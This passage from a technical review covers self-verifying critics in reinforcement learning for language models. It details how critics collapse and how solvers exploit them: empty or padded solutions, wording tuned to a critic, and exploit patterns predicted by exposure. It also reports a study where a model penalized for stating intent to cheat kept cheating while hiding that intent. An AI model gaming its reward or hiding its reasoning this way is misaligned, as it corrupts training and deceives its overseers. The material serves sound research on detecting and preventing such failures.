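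Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured this side effect in a model that generates images and scores how well they match a prompt. They blocked the second term in every run, so no gradient passed through the scores. The scorer shared the weights being trained in some runs and was frozen in others. Throughout training, they tested it on the same pairs of good and bad images. Its ranking score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, stayed at 0.812 when the scorer was frozen, but training lowered it to 0.630 when the scorer shared weights.

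However, most of the loss in image quality did not depend on sharing the scorer. Scores on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, fell by 9.4 points with the shared scorer and by 7.6 with the frozen one.

### Soft-SVeRL: a grader that approves everything

*Soft-SVeRL* shows the same problem in a language model. Researchers at Cohere trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and avoiding a certain word. The model graded its own responses against a checklist, one requirement at a time, and received partial credit for each requirement it judged met. The researchers then measured its real performance on IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check.

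Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent over 400 updates. The paper calls this "always-yes collapse" and gives two causes. The first is "gradient coupling", the two-term problem described above. The second is "correlated priors", meaning that a model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of response that are easiest for it to write.

Another run in the paper suggests that a weak grader alone does not explain the fall. When a frozen copy of the initial model did the grading, the solver scored 73.8 percent after 200 updates, about where it began. The comparison is imperfect because that run was half as long.

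The remedy adds two terms to the objective:

$$J = J_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{part}}$$

J_gen is the reward for responses. J_ver rewards the model for grading labelled examples correctly. Some examples have known labels, and others are the model's own recent responses, which are labelled by its votes when those votes clearly favour one label. J_part measures how often the model approves items in responses that failed overall, so subtracting it discourages lenient grading.

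The best version sampled eight votes per item and reached 77.0 percent, a gain of 3.1 points. But these runs lasted only 100 updates, a quarter as long as the run that lost 19 points, so they can't show that the remedy prevents collapse in longer training. The solver gained much more from a stronger, separate grader, GPT-OSS-20B, reaching 82.4 percent after 200 updates.

If a response meets four of five requirements, the penalty discourages approval of the four that were met, even though those approvals are correct. This may be why a penalty weight of 0.5 gave a lower score (74.8 percent) than a weight of 0.1 (75.6 percent).

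### Critics that reject everything or avoid deciding

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite failure in one baseline, where the critic came to reject nearly every solution. They trained models without known answers, using the solver's most common answer to each problem as the label. The baseline, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, solved each problem, checked its solution and revised it if the check failed. Its accuracy after revision fell from about 45 percent to near zero, and the accuracy of its first attempts then collapsed too.

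Pan and colleagues blame an imbalance in the training data. Solutions that reach the majority answer resemble one another, while the others go wrong in many different ways, so the critic learns mostly from features of wrong solutions. CoVerRL instead trains the critic on equal numbers of checks for the most common and least common answers.

The effect of balancing follows from the GRPO formula. Let p₊ be the probability that the critic accepts a solution labelled right, p₋ the probability that it accepts one labelled wrong, and z₊ and z₋ the corresponding log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). With n₊ and n₋ checks of each kind, the average update to the critic is proportional to

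$$n_+ \sqrt{p_+ (1 - p_+)} \; \nabla z_+ \; - \; n_- \sqrt{p_- (1 - p_-)} \; \nabla z_-.$$

*CoVerRL* derives an approximate version of this for equal numbers of solutions labelled right and wrong. If a critic cannot yet tell right from wrong, so that p₊ = p₋, and it sees 8 solutions labelled right and 24 labelled wrong, the second term is three times as strong, and training favours rejecting everything more often. With equal numbers, the two terms cancel for any general shift towards approval or rejection, so training rewards only changes that separate the two groups. Like TANGO's reweighting, balancing the numbers can't restore a critic that has already collapsed.

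CoVerRL used GRPO where the baseline used PPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing. StepWiser provides a cleaner test because it removed only the balancing, and its critic became lenient.

Pan and colleagues also found that a small Qwen model verified solutions much less accurately when they turned off its extended reasoning. Its average output shrank from more than 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 training updates, and its checks became stock phrases such as "The answer is correct".

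A critic that gives numerical scores can also collapse to the middle of the scale. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model writes programs and scores them in pairs, and a set of tests determines which programs are right. If v is a program's score, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's reward for that program is

$$\begin{cases} 1 - |v - y| & \text{if } |v - y| \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

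Without the cut-off at 0.2, the critic learned to give every program a score of about 0.5, which always earns a reward of 0.5. If right and wrong programs are equally common and the critic can't tell them apart, guessing 0 or 1 also earns 0.5 on average, so the critic gains nothing by guessing. With the cut-off, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, while a guess still earns 0.5 on average. However, the cut-off also prevents the critic from expressing real uncertainty.

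### More agreement, less accuracy

Majority voting can make a solver more consistent but less accurate. Suppose 16 attempts at the coat problem are all wrong. Five give £76, and the other eleven give eleven different answers. The majority label is £76, so those five attempts are wrongly rewarded, while the other eleven correctly receive a reward of 0. Training then makes £76 more common. Once all 16 attempts give that answer, every reward is wrong, even though the average reward has risen from 0.31 to 1.

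Pan and colleagues call this the "consensus trap". When they trained a small Qwen model by majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95 to 80 percent, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70 percent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes a worse case. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within 260 updates, while the measured reward kept rising.

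Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why such collapses appear only when training covers many problems. Because the problems share weights, a push towards one answer on one problem also affects the others. In Ding's mathematical model, the number of problems needed for a collapse is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the strength of this coupling, so doubling the coupling cuts the number to about a quarter. Removing the shared direction in a small transformer prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

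CoVerRL tries to avoid this failure by having the critic check up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer. It discards the problem unless the critic accepts most of them. During training, the share of wrong majority answers that the critic rejected rose from about 22 to nearly 50 percent, while it rejected about 5 percent of right ones. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks after any revision, using Qwen3-1.7B.

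| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority voting alone | 33.0 |
| CoVerRL, critic not trained | 33.5 |
| CoVerRL, no filtering by the critic | 36.8 |
| CoVerRL | 38.7 |

On MATH500, the version with the frozen critic scored 64.6 percent, and the full method scored 71.9 percent. The model verified its own MATH500 solutions with only 56 percent accuracy before training, and with 81 percent after CoVerRL. The frozen critic's lower score is therefore evidence that an untrained critic is of little use, but it doesn't show what happens when a good critic is no longer updated while the solver keeps learning.

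About half of the wrong majority answers still pass the filter. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a riskier approach. In its experiments, checking improved on majority voting by more than 5 percent when the solver's answers varied widely, but not at all when nearly all the answers agreed. The method therefore accepts the majority answer as true whenever agreement is high, and trains the critic on those labels. If the solver gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, the critic learns to approve it.

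A second failure in *V1* was that the solver and critic could do well by making the critic's task trivial. When both programs in a pair were wrong, the critic earned full marks for scoring both near 0, which is easiest when the programs are obviously bad. The solver could then collapse into writing empty programs. These earned no reward from the tests, but when every attempt at a problem fails, the solver's own reward gives it no signal to return to writing real programs. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the critic only on pairs with at least one correct program.

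### Keeping the critic up to date

A critic that stays frozen while the generator learns can fall far behind. In Chen and Pan's experiment, a frozen scorer's rank correlation with an outside panel of image judges dropped from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed. Updating the critic on new examples helps little if the labels repeat its old mistakes. When they updated the scorer five times on new images that it had labelled itself, agreement recovered briefly after each update, but the peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

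Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (August 2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, had more success with outside labels. They studied creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. The critic writes advice, and the solver uses it to revise a draft. A fixed judge with 120 billion parameters scores whether the advice found a real weakness, whether the solver followed it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. The critic learns from this score through GRPO. The solver learns to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts.

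All the results below are for the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solver on WritingBench.

| Source of the advice | Score after training |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.33 |
| Untrained critic, 120 billion parameters | 75.41 |
| Critic trained to advise a 3-billion-parameter Llama | 74.62 |
| Critic trained to advise a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 | 75.08 |
| Critic trained to advise this solver | 75.96 |
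| The same, updated over three rounds | 76.72 |

An 8-billion-parameter critic trained for this solver did better than one trained for another model and better than a critic 15 times its size. This supports the idea that the usefulness of advice depends on which solver receives it. Updating the critic added 0.76 points, and human readers also preferred the result, by 36 to 5 with 8 ties. But each round also trained the solver on drafts and revisions from its latest version, so some of the gain may come from this fresher data.

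This system never uses the critic's judgments to reward the solver, so the solver gains nothing from a lenient critic. The fixed judge provides a stable standard, but that standard could become outdated in a longer training run.

It is also hard to tell when a critic needs updating. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) shows that comparing the critic's verdicts with the outcomes of the solver's latest work can become misleading because the solver has improved. Suppose a critic checks only arithmetic. Early in training, arithmetic slips cause most wrong answers, so the critic's verdicts predict outcomes well. Once the solver stops making such slips, the remaining failures have other causes and the verdicts predict almost nothing, although the critic is as accurate as before. A developer might then replace a good critic, or retrain it on solutions that contain hardly any arithmetic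 errors. Testing the critic on a fixed set of known errors, like Chen and Pan's image pairs, avoids this problem, but the set can't include kinds of error that appear later.

### What stops the drift

Checking the critic's verdicts against known answers helps because too much generosity then lowers its reward. In the invented example above, suppose the network is rewarded for grading when its verdicts match known answers. At the start it accepts 80 percent of right answers and rejects 70 percent of wrong ones, for an average of 0.75. The very generous grader accepts all the right answers but rejects only 10 percent of the wrong ones, so its average falls to 0.55.

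A training run may not need correct answers for every problem. In one experiment described in the review *Checking the Checkers*, having them for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. Even an inaccurate outside check can help. A tool-based verifier that was right in only 25 to 39 percent of the cases it approved improved on majority voting in all 15 comparisons when it was used to weight the votes, but made results worse when it was used to discard answers. The review also finds that methods with no outside signal only delay collapse and cannot correct an error the solver makes consistently.

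Correct labels do not stop a critic from exploiting a loophole in its reward. In *V1*, tests supplied correct labels throughout, but the critic still drifted toward middle scores until Singh and colleagues changed its reward formula.

Balancing the classes removes the critic's advantage from always giving the more common verdict, but it doesn't help detect errors that the solver and critic share. CoVerRL derives its two classes from the solver's own votes, so if a wrong majority answer passes the filter, the critic is rewarded for accepting it.

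Stopping the gradient through the grades removes the critic's direct incentive to grade generously. Giving the critic its own weights also prevents updates to the solver from changing the critic. Neither helps the critic keep up as the solver improves. Chen and Pan therefore combined a locked scorer with occasional outside judgments. They got better results on both of their benchmarks by having one image in 16 scored externally than by having a comparable outside judge score every image.

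### From whole answers to single steps

In most of these experiments, the critic grades whole answers or images. The two-term gradient applies equally to step rewards, so a network that writes and grades its own steps can raise its reward by approving more of them. However, the critic may collapse in a different direction when it grades steps. Most answers to hard problems are wrong, which favours a critic that rejects everything, but most individual steps are sound, even in many failed solutions, which favours one that approves everything. A critic that judges both answers and steps might need separate balancing for each, which none of these studies tests.

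The anchors are also weaker for verdicts on steps than for verdicts on final answers. As the coat problem showed for TANGO, a critic can reject a wrong final answer and still approve the steps that caused it. Balancing the step verdicts requires step labels, which a final answer doesn't provide.

*Soft-SVeRL* comes closest to step-level grading, since its model judges each checklist item separately. But its penalty would work poorly on solution steps. In the coat solution, it would discourage the critic from approving steps 1, 2 and 5, which are sound, as well as from approving any error it had missed.

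*VeriGate* (2026) tested a reward made only of a step critic's scores, multiplied together. That reward rose rapidly while the reward for right answers stayed nearly flat. The paper's own method uses step scores only for problems where the answer check gives no signal. It reduced the number of problems with no successful attempts faster than GRPO did, and the two rewards stayed better aligned. The answer check replaces the step scores as soon as some attempts succeed, which limits how long the solver can learn from the critic's mistakes alone.

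No one has yet tested whether a generative critic's step verdicts stay accurate through a long run in which it and the solver both learn mathematics. TANGO's developers could track this accuracy only on the last-letter task, where a program checks every step. Lean could supply the missing step labels for formal proofs.

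## How a solver learns to exploit its critic

A critic with high accuracy on a benchmark can still be unsafe as a reward, because training can make its rare mistakes common. The solver can even get a higher reward by exploiting one of these mistakes than by solving the problem correctly.

Suppose a critic accepts 95 percent of right solutions and rejects all wrong ones, except for one rare kind that it always accepts. If that kind makes up one in 500 of a benchmark's wrong solutions, accepting it lowers the critic's measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. In training, however, a wrong solution of that kind always earns a reward of 1, while a right solution earns 0.95 on average.

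### Why false approvals do more harm

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that false approvals limit best-of-N selection in a way that false rejections do not. Suppose a share p of the solver's solutions are right, and the critic accepts all of these and a share α of the wrong ones. As N grows, the probability that the chosen solution is right approaches

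$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)\alpha}.$$

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.3, accuracy never exceeds 45 percent, no matter how many solutions the solver samples. If the critic instead rejects 30 percent of correct solutions but accepts no wrong ones, a batch of 16 contains an accepted solution 91 percent of the time, and every accepted solution is correct. Larger batches bring accuracy close to 100 percent.

The theorem assumes a fixed solver and a yes-or-no verdict on each whole solution. In reinforcement learning, the asymmetry still holds if false rejections are random, because correct solutions still receive more reward on average than incorrect ones. It breaks down if false rejections are systematic, because a critic that rejects every use of a valid but unfamiliar method trains the solver to abandon that method.

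Agrawal and colleagues compared the error rates of several step critics on PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in single steps.

| Critic, 7 billion parameters | Writes reasoning | Wrong steps approved | Sound steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | no | 69% | 5% |
| ThinkPRM | yes | 49% | 17% |
| GenPRM | yes | 26% | 48% |
| PRISM | no | 47% | 13% |

The two generative critics approve fewer wrong steps than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but they also reject more of the correct ones, so part of the difference may be because they are stricter overall.

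PRISM is the paper's own critic, a retrained version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. In retraining, the critic sees a good and a bad next step for the same partial solution and learns to score the good one higher. Most of the bad steps are taken from later in the same solution, so no new human labels are needed for them. But such a step may be correct and only premature, so the critic partly learns the order of steps instead of their correctness.

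With PRISM as its only reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen solver reached 42.5 percent accuracy on GSM8K and 15.8 percent on MATH500, compared with 31.2 and 14.2 percent with the original critic. The paper doesn't include a run rewarded for correct answers, but its results for the original critic match those in *VeriGate* on all six benchmarks, so both papers probably describe the same run. In *VeriGate*, ordinary GRPO, which rewards correct answers, reached 71.1 percent on GSM8K and 39.8 percent on MATH500. Reducing false approvals made the critic a better reward, but checking answers still worked far better.

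### Training on a step critic's score alone

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, with a discriminative step critic as the only source of reward. They tested two critics in separate runs. The Skywork critic predicts the chance of success, so the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM checks for errors, so the reward was its lowest score for any step.

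| Critic | Reward during training | True accuracy | What the solver learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | at most 3 to 4% | elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | 1.0 within 100 updates | fell to 0% | one opening sentence with no mathematics |

These runs show that the critics can give nearly full marks to worthless work. They are weaker evidence of what the solver could have learned from a better reward, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, nearly all too hard for this solver, and the paper reports no run that based the reward on the true answers.

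To find out what had raised the Skywork scores, Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, but rewording the trained solver's solutions lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounts for 43 percent of the gain. Accuracy hardly changed, so the rest of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning either.

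Testing the critics without training a solver against them would have given false reassurance. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the score of a larger Skywork critic by only 0.02 on average. A gradient search for text that raises scores worked well against the small Skywork critic but failed against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Yet a solver trained with GRPO reached the maximum reward from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM within 100 updates.

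Generative critics are probably vulnerable to the same failure. An opening sentence with no mathematics contains no error, so a generative critic could correctly approve it as a step. The reward rule is at fault because it gives full marks to a solution with nothing to criticise. Rahman and colleagues' solvers exploited a generative critic differently, by appending a problem they had already solved.

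### Judge capability or the gap between judge and solver

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared the theory that exploitation depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the solver's with the theory that it depends on the judge alone. Wang trained solvers of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K against eight frozen judges, in 12 pairings. The judges were general models with no special training. They were given no reference solution and returned a one-word verdict on the whole answer without writing out any reasoning, so they were closer to discriminative critics than to generative ones.

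The table covers the 0.5-billion-parameter solver, which began with 33 percent accuracy. The second column gives the probability that, before training, the judge scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Judge | Ranking accuracy | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in updates 101 to 150 | Solver's accuracy after 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
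| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Solvers exploited more accurate judges less deeply. Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between a judge's ranking accuracy and the depth of exploitation was −0.69, with a 95 percent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the judge-solver gap and the depth of exploitation was −0.30, and its interval included zero.

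The speed of exploitation also counts against the gap theory. The smaller solver with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger gap than the larger solver with the 7-billion-parameter one, so the theory predicts that it would take longer to exploit its judge. It took about 26 updates, compared with 90 for the larger solver. A second planned comparison also went against the theory, but Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it solved problems about as well as the solver did, so the study doesn't show what happens when a solver becomes clearly more capable than its judge.

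No pairing raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger solver gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judge therefore caused the larger solver's lack of progress, but perhaps not the smaller one's.

The exploits were mostly ordinary wrong solutions in confident prose. In one that the strongest judge accepted, every step is right until the solver adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. A generative critic that redid the sum would catch this, so the rates in the table may overstate the risk for critics that write out their checks. But written reasoning isn't a complete defence. Wang describes an experiment by Yixin Liu and colleagues (2026) on tasks without checkable answers. Solvers easily exploited judges that did not reason. Solvers trained against reasoning judges scored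 well with a stronger judge, but partly by writing adversarial outputs.

### Predicting which exploit comes first

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a solver can be rewarded only for those it happens to hit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

The expected number of rewards a flawed pattern earns per update is the number of responses, times the share that show the pattern, times the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per update, a pattern that appears in 2 percent of responses and is accepted 60 percent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards. A pattern that appears in 1 percent and is accepted 90 percent of the time earns about 2.3. The first should take over sooner, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

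Lyu and colleagues tested this with seven judges that compared a final answer with a reference and did not grade steps. The judges included generative models and xVerify, which the paper describes as discriminative. The study used 14 known response patterns that contain no real mathematics. The original solver rarely produced such responses (only 19 of 174,760), so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples to make it produce them.

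Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one with the highest acceptance rate came first in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, in 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning examples, and recorded six predictions before training, all of which were right.

The study also gives direct evidence that a more accurate judge can be a worse reward. A judge with 97.9 percent accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from had 93.3 percent accuracy and was exploited in only one of three runs with the same starting solvers. The more accurate judge accepted some of the planted patterns far more often.

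All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Rewards are rarer there, so GRPO gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems. Blocking one exploit offered little protection. In two runs where the researchers blocked the previously dominant pattern, another took over, with a delay of only 10 updates in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, which a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could later replace.

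The calculation should also apply to step critics, since it doesn't depend on what the judge grades. The easy steps that solvers used as padding under CAPO have high exposure from the start, because solvers write them often and critics rightly accept them. But an audit can only measure patterns that someone has thought to look for, and the fluent wrong solutions in Wang's runs would be much harder to list in advance.

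### Do random verdicts make a critic safer?

A generative critic samples its critique, so it can give the same solution different verdicts on different occasions. This might seem to protect it, because the solver can't count on any particular exploit working. Let a(y) be the critic's average verdict on solution y, and ε the random part of one verdict, which averages zero for every y. The average update is then

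$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a(y) + \varepsilon)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[a(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

The noise disappears, but the systematic errors in a(y) remain. If the critic accepts 80 percent of correct solutions and 90 percent of solutions with a certain flaw, the flawed ones receive 0.1 more reward on average. A critic that always gave correct solutions exactly 0.8 and flawed ones exactly 0.9 would produce the same difference. Randomness makes individual updates less reliable and can slow learning, but it slows the learning of correct methods too. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the equation approximate but doesn't remove the bias. Averaging several critiques reduces ε but leaves a(y) unchanged.

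Any advantage of sampling verdicts over taking a majority vote comes from having a graded reward, and averaging the verdict probabilities provides one with less noise. Suppose the critic accepts a right solution 95 percent of the time and a flawed one 60 percent of the time. A majority vote over many critiques accepts both, while sampled verdicts preserve a difference of 0.35 in average reward. If the critic accepts the flawed solution only 40 percent of the time, the vote rejects it, but sampling still rewards it 40 percent of the time.

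In four of the six runs with predictions recorded in advance, Lyu and colleagues found that the solver's first exploit was one the judge accepted on only 61 to 69 percent of problems. Acceptance varied because of differences between problems, not because of repeated sampling. The solver learned the exploit even though the reward for it was unreliable.

Choosing at random among critics with different weaknesses does change a(y). Wang gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges partly fooled it. A mixed panel might therefore reward each exploit less, but none of the hacking studies trained a solver against one.

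### Letting the answer check overrule the critic

The step critic in *VeriGate*, which is discriminative, supplies rewards only when every solution in a group is wrong. Step j of solution i then receives

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k},$$

where r is the critic's score for a step, and c̄ and σ(c) are the mean and standard deviation of the sums over the group. If all the answers are right, the critic plays no part.

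The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen solver, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as the critic.

| Reward | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 71.1 | 15.1 | 39.8 | 15.3 |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 31.2 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.0 |
| Product of step scores, with gate | 71.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 15.5 |
| Summed step scores, no gate | 67.7 | 7.2 | 34.0 | 10.4 |
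| Summed step scores, with gate | 72.1 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 15.5 |

The gate prevented nearly all the damage, however the step scores were used in the reward. The benefit over rewarding final answers alone is less certain. Most of it comes from AMC, and a variant of GRPO with no critic scored higher on MATH500, at 44.4 percent.

Scores from a second critic, Math-Shepherd, also suggest that the gate reduces exploitation. On a set of hard problems, the solver trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from the critic used in its training and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. The gated solver averaged 0.20 from its training critic and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. Both solvers got fewer than 2 percent of answers right, so these scores mostly compare failed attempts, and Math-Shepherd can also misjudge them.

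The gate still lets the critic set the reward when every attempt at a problem fails, which is where the incentive to exploit it is strongest. Before training, the small solver failed every attempt on 46 percent of the MATH problems and on 83 percent of those in a harder set. *VeriGate* also shows that the critic's scores match correctness less well on harder problems, and acknowledges that the critic's biases can still affect those updates. Because step scores are positive, adding easy steps to a failed solution increases its summed reward. The gate also requires known answers, so it can't be used for many of the tasks where people most want a critic.

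### A critic trained without labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a discriminative step critic, uPRM, without human step labels or known answers. A language model reads a solution with a mark after each step, "+" for correct and "−" for wrong. The score for placing the first error at step j is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the marks:

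$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

The model scores about 13 solutions together, so that the marks on earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. The critic then learns to predict error positions that score well.

For comparison, the researchers trained a supervised critic from the same 14-billion-parameter model, using human labels for the same solutions. They used each critic as the only source of reward for three solvers.

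| Solver | Supervised critic | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | exploited within 50 updates | no sign of exploitation in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | exploited after several hundred updates | no sign of exploitation in 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-7B | exploited after about 30 updates | exploited after about 100 updates |

Solvers trained with the supervised critic learned to write empty or nearly empty responses, while Qwen2.5-7B, trained with uPRM, wrote one correct opening step and stopped. In the runs without exploitation, uPRM was a good reward. Trained with it, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3 percent on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2 percent when trained on true answers.

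To explain the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third critic by ordinary supervised learning on labels produced by uPRM. Qwen2.5-7B no longer wrote empty responses, but it exploited this critic by putting its whole solution into one long step. The kind of exploit therefore depends mostly on the labels rather than the training method. Adding a reward for correct answers on 10 percent of the data did not reliably delay exploitation, and in one case exploitation began earlier.

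uPRM averages only 48 on ProcessBench, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Tiwari and colleagues' solver exploited within 100 updates, scores 73.5. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the more accurate critic was clearly not safe. Nor is uPRM safe in general, since it withstood two solvers and failed with a third.

### Minimum, mean and sum

The way a program combines step scores determines which exploits raise the reward. The next table uses the invented probabilities from the coat problem, where the five steps score 0.99, 0.98, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.90. It also includes a version with five added trivial steps that score 0.99 each, and a version that keeps only the first step.

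| Rule | Original solution | Five trivial steps added | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.92 | 7.87 | 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give the general formula for padding. Adding m steps with mean score ū to k steps with mean score r̄ changes the mean by

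$$\frac{m}{k + m}(\bar{u} - \bar{r}),$$

while added steps can never raise the minimum. They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by editing correct solutions to make the final answer wrong and searching for edits that raised the score. On GSM8K they found 44 such edits under the mean and one under the minimum. On MATH500 there were 41 and 19, but the largest increase under the minimum was 0.02, compared with 0.23 under the mean. They did not train a solver, so the experiment covers only the edits they tried.

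The last column of the table shows why using the minimum step score isn't enough. Cutting the solution to one harmless step raises its minimum from 0.02 to 0.99. Solvers found this exploit against both Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and uPRM when the reward was based on the lowest step score. Using the sum removes the incentive to stop early but rewards padding. Giving credit only to complete solutions with a final answer would block the one-sentence responses, but it wouldn't block a complete solution with an error that the critic misses.

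A developer can also retrain the critic on the exploits it accepted. Shihab and Afrin did this and then searched new problems for exploits. The share of problems with a successful edit fell from 14.8 percent to between 3.7 and 7.4 percent, but the worst remaining edits still raised the score by about two thirds as much as before.

### Effects on visible reasoning

People who monitor a model often read its written reasoning for signs of how it reached an answer. Rewarding that text encourages the solver to write what the critic approves of, whether or not it reflects how the solver works. The rewording test by Tiwari and colleagues shows that training can change the style of the steps to suit a critic, though it doesn't measure whether the steps reflect how the solver reached its answer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Bowen Baker and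 colleagues at OpenAI (2025), provides more direct evidence. They penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and after heavy training the model still cheated but hid the intention. Checking mathematical steps is different from penalizing stated intentions, and the experiments in this section don't show how strong the effect would be with a critic that does so.

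## What written criticism costs during training

Longer critiques, repeated votes and panels of critics may make a reward more reliable, but they use computation that could generate more rollouts. Few papers report all of this computation, so a simple model helps to compare methods.

### Counting tokens

Suppose a solution has T tokens in n steps. A critic that writes c tokens about each step writes nc tokens altogether. The alternative used for Monte Carlo labels is to sample M continuations from each step, which average about half a solution each. As multiples of the solution's length, the two costs are

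$$\text{critiques: } \frac{nc}{T}, \qquad \text{continuations: } \frac{Mn}{2}.$$

The 7-billion-parameter solver that Xiong and colleagues trained to divide its own solutions into steps wrote 768 tokens in 6.8 steps on average. The table assumes 500 critic tokens per step. GenAC's critic averages about 300 per segment, while StepWiser's may write up to 3,096. For critiques of a whole solution, the table uses CAPO's limit of 2,048 tokens, so typical critiques will be shorter. The longer solution in the table has 150 steps of 30 tokens, which is what Xiong and colleagues found when they split long-reasoning models' solutions at blank lines.

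| Method | 768-token solution | Multiple | 4,500-token solution | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critique of each step | 3,400 | 4.4 | 75,000 | 17 |
| One critique of the whole solution | 2,048 | 2.7 | 2,048 | 0.5 |
| Four critiques of the whole solution | 8,192 | 10.7 | 8,192 | 1.8 |
| 16 continuations from each step | 42,000 | 54 | 5.4 million | 1,200 |

When the critic writes a separate critique of each step, how much it writes relative to the solution depends on the length of the steps. At 30 tokens per step, the critic writes about 17 tokens for each token the solver writes. Merging the 150 pieces into chunks of about 113 tokens, the average in StepWiser's data, leaves 40 chunks and reduces the critic's output to 20,000 tokens. How the reasoning is divided therefore matters much more when it is long.

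A single-pass critique uses even less compute, but 2,048 tokens spread over 150 steps is only about 14 tokens per step. That is enough to list the wrong steps but not to redo every calculation, so part of the saving comes from checking less.

### Critic size and rereading

Tokens from different models take different amounts of computation. Shan and colleagues use a standard approximation for a model with P parameters: reading or writing a token takes 2P operations, recomputing its probability before an update takes another 2P, and training on it takes 6P. Each token in a solver's rollout therefore takes 10P operations, while a token from a fixed critic takes 2P.

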